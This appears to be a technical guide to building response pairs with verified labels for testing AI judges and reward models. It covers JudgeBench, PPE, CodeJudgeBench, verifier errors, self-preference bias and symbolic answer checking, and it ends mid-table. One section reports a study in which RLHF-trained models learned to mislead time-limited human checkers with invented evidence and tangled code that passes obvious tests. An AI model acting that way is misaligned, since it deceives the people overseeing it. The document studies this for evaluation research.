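# How to build response pairs with verified labels for testing AI judges

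## What a labelled response pair is and why judges are tested on it

Companies that build language models need to tell good answers from bad ones far more often than they could pay people to do it, so they give much of the work to other models. A judge is a model that reads a question and one or more responses, then picks the better response or marks each one as correct or incorrect. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) and described three forms of it. The judge can compare two answers and pick one or declare a tie, score a single answer, or grade using a reference solution. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, called it a standard tool.

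A reward model does a similar job with a number. It is a language model that developers have retrained to put out one score for a response in place of text. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe: people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the model to score the preferred one higher. If the two scores are r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the first response is

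exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

so a lead of one point means about 73%. To use a reward model as a judge, one compares the two scores and takes the higher.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that judges and reward models rank and compare other models, supply the reward during training, and pick the best of several candidate responses when a model answers a user. When a calculation or a test run can settle whether an answer is right, developers can train on that check directly. When no exact answer exists, they use judges and reward models instead, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the scores remain proxies for what the developers want. Judges are therefore mostly used where their verdicts are hard to check, and one way to test them is on questions whose answers can be checked easily.

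Such a test is made up of response pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same question, one labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. Here is an invented example.

| | |
|---|---|
| **Question** | How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? |
| **Response 1** | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Multiples of 15 are in both lists, and there are 7 of them, so the total is 33 + 20 − 7 = 46. |
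| **Response 2** | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Multiples of 15 are in both lists, and there are 6 of them, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. |
| **Label** | Response 2 is correct. |

The two responses use the same method and nearly the same words. Response 1 miscounts the multiples of 15 (they are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90), and everything after the miscount follows correctly from it. A judge can't use tone or layout to tell which response is better. Scoring the judge doesn't require an opinion either, since it only involves checking whether the judge picked Response 2.

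Each pair starts from a problem in a source dataset, which is an existing set of problems and answers. The label comes from the answer key, the answer that the dataset records as correct, which is 47 in this case. Keys are sometimes wrong, and a key of 46 would reverse the label and penalise every judge that counted correctly. A verifier is the procedure that marks a response correct or incorrect. It may match strings, compare two formulas symbolically or, for code, run tests. The generator is the model that wrote the responses.

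Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. A false pass is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. For example, a crude verifier that searches for "47" anywhere in the text would accept a response that mentions 47 but gives 46 as its final answer. A false fail is a correct response that the verifier rejects, perhaps because it gives the answer as "forty-seven". A pair can end up with two wrong responses after a false pass, or two right ones after a false fail, and the judge's score on such a pair doesn't measure whether it can tell a right response from a wrong one.

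### Why human votes are weak labels on hard problems

For much of what chatbots do, the only standard for which response is better is what people prefer. One correct response may be detailed and another short and direct, and *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between them as having no objectively right answer. A competition maths problem does have a right answer, but people in a hurry often miss it, so their preferences can't be relied on to label the responses.

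The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 35 experienced readers checked a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts. The readers accepted 41% to 47% of the model's wrong answers, depending on the set-up, and the students accepted about 30% of the faulty programs.

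Those results came from the models before RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to earn the approval of human raters or of a stand-in for them. After RLHF, the shares rose to between 65% and 70% for the readers and 48% for the students, although the models had barely improved at either task. Each reading question had two options, so the readers would have caught more of the wrong answers by guessing at random. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise wasn't due to a lack of effort. Instead, the retrained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a student was likely to think of.

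The models in that experiment were small by present standards, and the time limits were tight. People with more time would do better. The correct answers to the reading questions also came from people, three to five per question, who worked without a time limit. The experiment is therefore evidence against quick votes more than against human judgement. However, the large public collections consist of quick votes, and Wen and colleagues estimate that a typical one takes about a minute.

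Quick votes also tend to favour formatting and length. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly votes favour various traits. More structured formatting scored 0.17, greater verbosity 0.16, and being more factually correct 0.11. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from a French arena. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8%, after adjustment for the other features they measured. They are rightly cautious about this, since a longer answer may win because it is more complete, and an association in voting data cannot separate length from completeness.

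A finding in *Worth the Wait?* (2026) is harder to explain away like that. When voters compared an answer that appeared on screen all at once with one that appeared gradually, as is usual, they chose the first in only 22% of the 474 decisive votes. They called the losing answers incomplete, superficial or incorrect. Whatever made them vote that way, the speed at which text appears has no bearing on whether it is true.

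Hired annotators have related weaknesses. According to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), their overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors, and they prefer responses with a more assertive tone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an account of building a large preference collection, notes that annotators may not know the subject when they label maths and code, and that language models proved more reliable there.

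Disagreement between annotators also limits how much a test can show. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for older preference sets at 60% to 70% because the annotators disagreed so often. A judge that scores 68% on such a set might be mediocre or might be as good as the labels allow.

### Instruction first, then correctness, then style

Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should first ask whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then whether its style suits human readers. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the response "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt to answer the question. "Madrid" alone should in turn beat an argument for Barcelona, however well written. Style should decide only between responses that pass the first two tests. According to Tan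 and colleagues, raters faced with a hard problem tend to break this order by choosing a more plausible or longer response over the correct one.

The ordering helps people who build pairs because, when both responses make a real attempt at the question, correctness alone determines the label and no one has to weigh accuracy against style.

Tan and colleagues propose this as a rule, not as a finding about how judges behave. Cao and colleagues estimated from judges' choices how much weight each judge gave to different qualities, and one model, Gemma-3-27B, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. That may suit some conversations, but it is a defect in a model that is supposed to grade proofs, and pairs with verified labels are a way to find it.

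### From votes to verified answers

Early tests of judges measured how often they agreed with human votes. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected about 3,000 expert votes on models' answers, and added 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But in a small experiment in the same paper, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. When it was also given a reference solution, it failed in only 3 of 20 trials.

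LLMBar followed in October 2023. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in more engaging prose. One method paired a weaker model's answer to the instruction with a polished answer to a related instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues examined every pair themselves, and expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels. People still supplied the labels, but they applied a stated criterion, which is much easier to agree on than a preference.

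In March 2024, RewardBench added answers that someone had already marked right or wrong to its chat and safety material. Lambert and colleagues made 447 pairs from PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions with human marks on the individual steps. Each pair contains a reference answer and a model's faulty solution. They also paired working code with a buggy version from HumanEvalPack, a set of programming problems, which gave 164 pairs in each of six programming languages. Within months, there was little room left to improve on these sections. Tan and colleagues report a top accuracy of 97% on them and suspect that reward models had seen some of the data in training.

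Two projects then turned the verified pair into a general method in October 2024. JudgeBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, both sampled many responses from one model and sorted them using the source dataset's own checks. PPE also included a separate set of 16,038 human votes, so that human labels could be compared with verified ones.

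The choice of label greatly affects how much judges' scores differ. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on several of these tests. The judges' scores, corrected for chance agreement, spread 4.5 times more widely on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness, than on MT-Bench, where they record votes.

Newer test sets have mostly varied the material being judged. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced recycled prompts with new ones written by people, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Li and colleagues planted four specified types of error in otherwise good answers. *RankJudge* (2026) extends the idea to whole conversations, generated in pairs so that one is unambiguously worse.

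### The steps of construction

A builder starts with a source dataset hard enough that the generator sometimes fails, and has the generator answer each question several times. The verifier marks every response. A question with at least one correct and one incorrect response is a mixed-outcome question, and it yields a pair directly. The mistake in that pair is a natural error, meaning that the generator made it in an ordinary attempt at the question. The builder can also create a pair by deliberately writing a mistake into a copy of a correct response, which makes an inserted error. Next, the builder looks for surface cues, which are features such as length or formatting that predict the label without any check of correctness, and removes them or balances them across the set. The builder then searches for wrong labels. Finally, the builder gives the judge every pair twice, with the responses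 in swapped order, because many judges favour a response for being first or for being second. The judge's two-order accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the correct response both times.

A label made this way can be wrong if the answer key or the verifier is wrong, or if the response with the correct final answer is not the better response. Frick and colleagues explicitly assume that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That usually seems safe, but a model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice question and surround it with nonsense. Partly to keep such guesses out, Frick and colleagues discarded most questions that the generator answered correctly less than a tenth of the time. Cao and colleagues note a milder version of the problem, in which the response with the correct final answer is harder to read than the other response or leaves out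 more of the reasoning.

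## Choosing problems and sampling correct and incorrect responses

A builder has to choose the problems and the model that will answer them. The two choices depend on each other, because the model determines which problems get both correct and incorrect responses.

### What a source dataset needs

Problem difficulty has to suit the model that generates the responses. A 2026 model may answer almost every problem correctly in a dataset that suited 2024 models.

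The verifier matters as much as the questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an audit of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the widely used evaluation framework HELM. About 30 were faulty. Roughly one of those had a wrong answer key, one was ambiguous, and the rest had faulty automatic grading. Relying on such grading could fill a test with correct responses labelled incorrect. Reading a few dozen of the verifier's verdicts before paying for thousands of responses takes little time.

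Recent problems are safer than old ones because a judge that saw a problem during training may remember the answer and pick the response that matches it, without checking either solution. Tan and colleagues took JudgeBench's coding problems from LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new problems from programming contests, and its reasoning and maths problems from LiveBench, which adds questions every month. But the largest part of JudgeBench comes from MMLU-Pro, a fixed set of 12,032 college-level exam questions filtered from an older set, so a judge may well have seen those questions in training.

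Problems that are new to current judges may also end up in the training data of later ones. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and the training data of a judge trained on text from 2026 could include solutions to all of them. Each problem's publication date is worth keeping in the finished set so that later users can drop problems published before a judge's training cutoff.

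Finally, the source's licence has to allow redistribution, because a published pair reprints the question and a coding pair may need the tests as well. The builder should then state a licence for the new set. Malik and colleagues, for example, released the RewardBench 2 data under ODC-By, which permits reuse with attribution, and the code under Apache 2.0. Most of their prompts came from real chatbot conversations collected with the users' consent.

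### The JudgeBench procedure

Tan and colleagues designed their procedure to work on any dataset that has an answer key and a verifier. It has five steps.

1. Take a sample of questions. From MMLU-Pro, they drew 100 at random from each of its 14 disciplines, which made 1,400.
2. Have one strong model answer each question k times. They used GPT-4o.
3. Run the source dataset's own verifier on every response. Tan and colleagues also had a second model check the verdicts, and dropped the responses on which the two disagreed.
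4. Discard every question whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.
5. Pair a correct response with an incorrect one for each question that remains.

GPT-4o gave both a correct and an incorrect response to 347 of the 1,400 questions (25%). When Tan and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator instead, it did so for only 233 (17%). From each set, they then picked 11 pairs at random per discipline, so that each discipline, such as law or physics, had equal weight regardless of how difficult its questions were for the generator.

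| Category | Source dataset | Pairs by GPT-4o | Pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 51 |
| Maths | LiveBench | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 31 |
| Total | | 350 | 270 |

The 350 pairs by GPT-4o are the main set. (An appendix to the paper gives 46 maths pairs, but only 56 fits the total.)

Tan and colleagues checked whether such a small test was large enough by expanding the knowledge part from 154 pairs to 770. The six judges they tried kept the same ranking, although individual scores moved by up to 4.3 points. A set of this size can therefore distinguish judges whose scores are far apart, but a difference of two or three points means little.

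### How many questions survive

Suppose that the generator answers a certain question correctly with probability p, and that it makes k independent attempts. All k are correct with probability p^k (p multiplied by itself k times), and all k are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^k. These are the only two ways for a question to fail step 4, and they can't both happen, so the probability of a mixed outcome is

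1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

With eight attempts, a question that the generator gets right half the time has a 0.99 probability of being kept. The probability falls to 0.57 if the generator gets the question right 90% of the time, and to 0.08 at 99%. The formula is symmetrical, so the probability is also 0.08 for a question that the generator gets right only 1% of the time.

When errors are rare, the yield of usable questions is roughly k(1 − p), where k is the number of attempts per question and p is the probability that an attempt is correct. Doubling k therefore doubles both the yield and the number of responses to generate. At p = 0.99, the builder needs about 100 responses per usable question whether k is 4 or 8. A large k makes sense when good questions are scarce and responses are cheap to generate. Otherwise, it is better to find harder problems.

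The formula applies to a single question, and the yield of a whole dataset is the average over its questions. Unless all the questions are equally hard, this average is lower than the yield the formula gives for the average p. In the extreme case, a generator that always solves half the questions and never solves the other half has an average p of 0.5 but a yield of zero. A pilot run on 50 or 100 questions is therefore a much better guide than average accuracy to how many pairs a dataset will give.

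The attempts also have to differ. Developers control the randomness of a model's output with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so eight attempts are little more useful than one. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) sampled eight GPT-4o responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 to build pairs on instruction following. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) mostly used 0.7.

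For CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues gave the same 1,055 problems to seven generators and kept one pair for each problem on which a generator produced both correct and incorrect responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash yielded 430 pairs (41% of the problems), Claude 3.7 Sonnet 325 (31%), Gemini 2.5 Pro 256 (24%) and Claude 4 Opus 200 (19%). Flash-Lite, the weakest of the Gemini models, yielded 389, fewer than Flash, presumably because it failed every attempt on more problems.

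### More attempts and a stricter filter

PPE, the other project of October 2024, takes the same approach on a larger scale. Frick and colleagues used five source datasets: MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MBPP-Plus (short programming tasks) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). They generated responses with four fairly small models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered up to 500 questions from each dataset, 32 times per question.

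They then removed questions whose responses were all correct or all incorrect and, with some exceptions, those on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. With 32 responses per question, between 4 and 28 normally had to be correct. From the remaining questions, they drew 128 per generator and dataset. That would make 2,560 questions, but the finished set has 2,555, with 81,760 responses. For judges that compare two responses at a time, they drew five pairs per question, or about 12,800 pairs in total, but five pairs on the same question carry less information than five pairs on different questions.

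The table shows how much stricter this filter is than a simple requirement of a mixed outcome.

| Probability p that the generator is right | Mixed outcome in 8 attempts | Mixed outcome in 32 attempts | 4 to 28 correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |

At p = 0.99, making 32 attempts more than triples the number of questions with both correct and incorrect responses, but the filter then removes nearly all of them. Frick and colleagues wanted to exclude lucky guesses at the bottom of the range and questions that are too easy at the top.

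There is another reason to drop the easy questions, which is that they magnify the verifier's mistakes. Take a verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of correct responses and makes no other errors. If the generator is right half the time, about 1% of the rejected responses are actually correct. If it is right 99% of the time, real errors are as rare as false fails, and about half of the rejected responses are correct. The verifier is equally good in both cases, but half of the second set of pairs would have no incorrect response in them. The same thing happens in reverse on very hard questions, where false passes crowd out the few correct responses. (Wrong answer keys also tend to collect among mixed-outcome questions, so the labels need a separate check once the set is finished.)

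Builders who take only a few samples can't apply this filter, and they may not notice how many of their pairs depend on a single failure. In a version of CodeJudgeBench with five responses per problem, three generators together produced 1,011 problems with both correct and incorrect responses. On 588 of these, more than half, only one of the five responses failed the tests, so any pair had to use it as the incorrect response. This is fine if the tests are reliable, but a correct response that occasionally times out on a slow machine would be labeled incorrect.

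For most purposes, a reasonable compromise is to sample 8 responses to every question, then 24 more for each question where only one response was correct or only one was incorrect. The extra samples show whether that one response was a fluke.

### One generator or several

Tan and colleagues rejected the most obvious method, which is to get the correct response from a strong model and the incorrect one from a weak model. They had three reasons: the weak model's errors may be too easy to spot, a judge may learn to recognise the better model by its style, and judges may favour responses they wrote themselves.

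The evidence for the first reason is good. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, solve about 4,400 problems and then mark one another's responses as correct or incorrect. As the generator got stronger, judges caught far fewer of its errors and accepted its correct responses only slightly more often. Judges were better at recognising correct responses to easier problems, but the share of errors they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty.

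A builder can therefore adjust how hard each response in a pair is to judge. A stronger generator makes the incorrect response more convincing, and a harder problem makes the correct response harder to confirm. Zhou and colleagues tested verdicts on single responses, so the effects may not carry over exactly to pairs, but there is no obvious reason for them to reverse.

The second reason is also sound. Two responses from the same model are similar in style by default, and in JudgeBench the average lengths of the correct and incorrect responses differ by about one token (a word or part of a word) in 560.

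The third reason is more complicated, because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines the bias as the difference between how often a judge prefers its own response and how often that response is better. If a judge picks its own response 70% of the time and that response is better 65% of the time, the bias is 5 points, rather than the 20 points you would get by comparing 70% with an even split.

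In studies that control for quality to some degree, self-preference bias looks modest and goes in both directions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that the effect is real but small, and that style accounts for most of it. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias weakened but never disappeared when only generators of similar ability were compared.

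A builder can't correct for a bias whose direction changes from judge to judge. Generating both responses in a pair with the same model avoids most of the problem, since a judge then wrote either both or neither.

#### The penalty for judging one's own responses

Using a single generator also biases the set, because its questions are those that this model answers correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. Tan and colleagues expected that the model would also have trouble telling its correct responses from its incorrect ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's.

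Claude dropped 19.5 points partly because its pairs were harder for other judges too. If that were the only reason, both judges should have lost about the same amount on Claude's pairs, but GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points. Assuming that the effects simply add up, the difference of 16.8 points is a rough estimate of the sum of the two models' penalties for judging their own work, an average of 8.4 points per model.

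The estimate is imprecise because it is based on a few hundred pairs. The two sets also have different mixes of subjects, with more knowledge questions in Claude's, but reweighting the scores on GPT-4o's pairs to match Claude's mix changes them by about one point at most.

The generator may be worse at judging these pairs simply because it can't solve the questions. In JudgeBench, overall accuracy was similar on the two tasks. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions in its own set and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. The two rates differed much more within subjects. GPT-4o was 16 points better at judging maths than at solving it, and 14 points worse at judging code.

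A model that fails to solve a problem can sometimes see where it went wrong, so a generator may still be able to judge its own pairs. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard maths problems step by step. On nearly every problem, the share of steps they judged accurately was higher than the share they had written correctly. Some of that advantage may be luck, since marking a step is a choice between only two options.

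*Verification Mirage* (2026) suggests a more specific cause than general inability. Six models judged 1,200 responses, half of them correct, to questions about medical images, without being told who had written them. The models were more lenient towards their own responses, and on average this extra leniency was greater when the response was wrong. A model with this bias would do badly on its own pairs even if it judged other pairs as well as its rivals did, because the extra leniency would favour the incorrect response.

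Results from CodeJudgeBench suggest that the penalty exists for newer models but is smaller. Jiang and colleagues report the scores of 12 judges on pairs generated by three models, which are also among the judges. The table compares these three models' scores with the average of the 12 judges on the same pairs, in percentage points.

| Judge | Pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
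|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **+10.7** | +13.5 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.0 | **+0.3** | +6.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.8 | −3.2 | **−6.1** |

Each judge does worst, relative to the others, on its own pairs (in bold). Gemini 2.5 Pro falls 1.5 points short of its average on the other two sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.4 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.1 points. These differences are small and come from only three judges, but neighbouring judges in a ranking are often only a few points apart.

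The 12 judges tested by Jiang and colleagues averaged 79% on the pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 62% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two sets contain different problems. Each generator's pairs come from the problems on which it had mixed results, so a stronger generator contributes harder problems and subtler bugs. The averages would likely differ even if the judges responded only to correctness. The paper suggests that judges may also be reacting to coding style or formatting, which is possible, but that conclusion seems too strong to draw from this difference.

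#### One generator per pair, several per set

The arguments for a single generator mostly concern the two responses within a pair, while the arguments for variety, and the penalty, concern the whole set. A builder can satisfy both by taking each pair from one generator and using several generators across the set, as PPE and CodeJudgeBench do. No judge is then tested only on its own mistakes, and the builder can report scores separately for each generator and exclude the pairs a judge generated when ranking that judge.

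This costs more, and the weaker generators contribute easier pairs, so an overall average depends on how many pairs each generator supplied. Reporting scores separately for each generator solves that problem too. The simplest precaution for those who use JudgeBench as it is is to run both of its sets. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which compares fast judges with conventional ones, ran both sets on four judges in November 2026.

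Pairs from two different models are still useful because judges often compare different models in practice. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes both same-model and different-model pairs and scores them separately. Each pair should be labelled by kind, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a judge had found the error or recognised the model that writes better.

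### What newer sets have changed

JudgeBench's procedure is still useful, but its coding pairs have become too easy for the best judges. Jiang and colleagues report that these judges were close to perfect on the pairs by 2025, and attribute this to the use of GPT-4o as the generator. They built their own set with the same procedure but different generators. To get more pairs from the same problems, they gave each failed program back to a generator with its error message, asked for a repair, and then paired a successful repair with an unsuccessful one. This produced 2,409 pairs, compared with 2,103 from the original task. In another 840 pairs, the judge has to decide which of two unit tests is correct, which brings the total to 5,352.

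Testing a judge on responses from old generators can make it look better than it is. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, took 20 responses per question from each of nine models and sorted the models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They built each pair from a single model's responses and trained judges on the weak group's pairs. All nine combinations of judge model and training method scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the strong group's pairs. A judge's score on pairs from 2024 therefore probably overstates how well it will do on current responses, particularly if its developers trained it on responses from the same period.

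*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces USACO-Judge, a dataset that combines fresh problems with control over how wrong the incorrect responses are. It uses 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and five human programmers wrote its 900 programs, a third of which are correct. The contest gives partial scores, so Deng and colleagues could spread the incorrect programs over five bands, from those that fail most of the tests to near misses. They also selected programs with different structures to avoid many copies of the same solution, then reran every program and kept only those that got their original score again.

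USACO-Judge presents programs one at a time, but its use of partial scores would also work for pairs. Partial scores let a builder choose whether the incorrect response is nearly right or badly wrong, which a pass-or-fail verifier can't do. However, Deng and colleagues couldn't find enough near misses on the easier problems to fill the top band.

Malik and colleagues made nearly the opposite choices for RewardBench 2, taking responses from 20 models and, in most parts of the set, putting one correct response with three incorrect ones. This lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. They also checked that the new prompts didn't overlap with 20 widely used tests. *VerifyBench* (2025), which tests judges that are given a reference answer, also draws on many models, each supplying roughly 2% to 7% of the main set.

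New questions from users come without an answer key. For the 183 maths questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took the most common answer among the models' responses as a provisional key and then checked every item by hand. For the 475 factual questions, they accepted a label when two language models independently agreed on it, and checked only a sample. The maths labels may be as good as those from a published key, but the factual labels are weaker because a judge that spots an error both models missed will lose a point for it. A builder who needs labels that don't depend on any model's output is better off with contest problems from the past few months, which have official answers.

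## Checking answers to maths, multiple-choice and factual questions

An official answer only helps if the verifier can find the final answer in a response and recognise it in whatever form it takes. Most verifiers for text therefore extract the final answer, then compare it with the official one. Extraction can be difficult because models don't always put their answers where the instructions tell them to.

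### Option letters

Multiple-choice questions have the simplest keys, a single letter each, but a crude verifier can still make mistakes. For example, it might take the last capital letter from A to J in the response. If the response ends with "The answer is C. I hope this helps!", the verifier extracts I instead of C. This produces a false fail if the key is C and a false pass if the key is I.

Tan and colleagues avoided this in JudgeBench by telling the model to write its chosen letter five times in a row, a string that almost never appears in ordinary prose. For the MMLU-Pro questions, their verifier searched for the last run of five identical capitals from A to J and compared that letter with the answer key.

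Models sometimes get the format wrong, though. When asked which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right, GPT-4o correctly chose the left lateral pterygoid, option I, but ended its response with "IIIIi". The last character is lower case, so the search found nothing and the verifier rejected a correct response.

Some false fails come from faulty answer options. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for suspicious items in seven test sets. One item, from a multiple-choice version of MATH, asks for the polar coordinates of the point (−4, 0). Two of the four options are (4, π), and they differ only by a space in the code that displays them. Only one is keyed as correct, so a response that picks the other fails.

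### A second check by a model

If the first check wrongly fails a response for a typing slip such as "IIIIi", a judge can pick the "correct" response just by noticing the slip. Tan and colleagues used a second check to guard against this. They gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the response and the key, asked whether the response selected the correct option regardless of format, and dropped the response if the two checks gave different results.

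The two checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's 7,000 responses to the MMLU-Pro questions, and on 99.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Tan and colleagues looked through the disagreements and found that format errors had caused them. For GPT-4o, the checks disagreed on about 160 responses, nearly all of which would have been labelled incorrect.

Dropping a response when the two checks disagree does little harm, because it is easy to generate another. A wrong label then remains only if both checks make the same error. If the first check wrongly rejects 2% of correct responses and the second 3%, and their errors are independent, both will reject the same correct response 0.06% of the time. In practice the errors are less independent, because a badly formatted response can cause errors in both checks. Both checks also use the same answer key, so neither can detect an error in it.

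Land and Bikel found several JudgeBench pairs that got through anyway. In one, the points P(d, −d) and Q(12 − d, 2d − 6) lie on a circle centred on the origin, and the question asks for the sum of the two possible values of d. Both points are the same distance from the origin, which gives d² − 16d + 60 = 0. So d is 6 or 10, and the sum is 16, option E. Both responses solve the equation and choose the right letter, so the pair has no mathematical error for a judge to find. Both also break the question's instruction to repeat the letter exactly five times.

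In another pair, the correct answer is again E, with a value of 14. The response labelled correct gives 14 but never states a letter, while the one labelled incorrect writes E eight times in a row and is, if anything, closer to what the question asked for. A search for five Es in a row would have found a match within the eight, but the maths pairs relied on LiveBench's own grader, which according to Land and Bikel checks the repeated letter strictly.

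In a third pair, both responses correctly answer 4, and LiveBench's grader accepts both. One ends with "bold 4", echoing the instruction to put the answer in bold. Land and Bikel believe that GPT-4o-mini read this answer as "bold" and that the pair stayed in the set despite the disagreement. Their explanation is hard to follow, because the response they say GPT-4o-mini misread is the one labelled correct.

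Another simple check is to ask a model whether the two responses reach the same answer and discard the pair if they do. This would probably have caught all three pairs.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, handle missing answers differently. When their program can't find a final answer, they add "Thinking time ended. My final answer is" and let the model continue. This keeps responses from failing only because of their format. Anyone building pairs should use the continuation only to decide the label, because leaving it in the response would create a surface cue.

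### Mathematical expressions

Multiple choice makes answers easy to verify, but it also makes the questions easier. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, removed the options from maths and engineering questions whose answers were formulas or similar objects. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69% to 63%, and that of Qwen3-235B from 69% to 56%. Some drop is inevitable when a model can no longer guess, but in one example Qwen3-235B had clearly been working backwards from the options. Without options, the verifier has to recognise a correct formula in any equivalent form.

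Symbolic verifiers usually use SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, often through math-verify, a package that extracts answers and compares them with the answer key. A symbolic verifier typically works as follows.

1. Find the final answer, usually in a box that the question asked for.
2. Strip out formatting, such as dollar signs and spacing commands.
3. Turn the remaining text into a mathematical object, such as a number, a formula or an interval.
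4. Subtract the key from the answer and simplify. If the result is 0, they match. (For intervals and other sets, compare the sets directly.)
5. If that doesn't settle it, substitute several values for the variables and compare the results.

The expressions (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 don't match as text, but a verifier can show that they are equal by simplifying their difference to 0. Simplification can't settle every case. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can decide, for every formula built from a fairly small set of common functions, whether it equals zero. When simplification is inconclusive, the verifier usually rejects the response, even if it is correct. Substituting numbers can instead lead a verifier to accept a wrong answer. For example, √(x²) and x are equal at every positive value of x but differ when x is negative, so a verifier that tries only positive values will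 accept one for the other.

#### One interval in three forms

Most errors happen earlier, when the verifier turns text into mathematics. In one question from MATH, the task is to find the possible values of x² + 5x + 6 given that x² − 5x + 6 < 0. The condition factorises as (x − 2)(x − 3) < 0, so x lies between 2 and 3, and x² + 5x + 6 takes every value between 20 and 30. The key is (20, 30), where the round brackets mean that 20 and 30 themselves are excluded.

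A model could write this correctly in at least three ways. The table shows how three simple verifiers would treat these correct forms and a wrong answer whose square bracket includes 20.

| Final answer | Correct? | Match the exact text | Match the first and last numbers | Compare as sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 30) | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| {y : 20 < y < 30} | Yes | **Reject** | Accept | Accept, if it can read the notation |
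| 20 < x² + 5x + 6 < 30 | Yes | **Reject** | Accept | **Reject**, if it solves for x |
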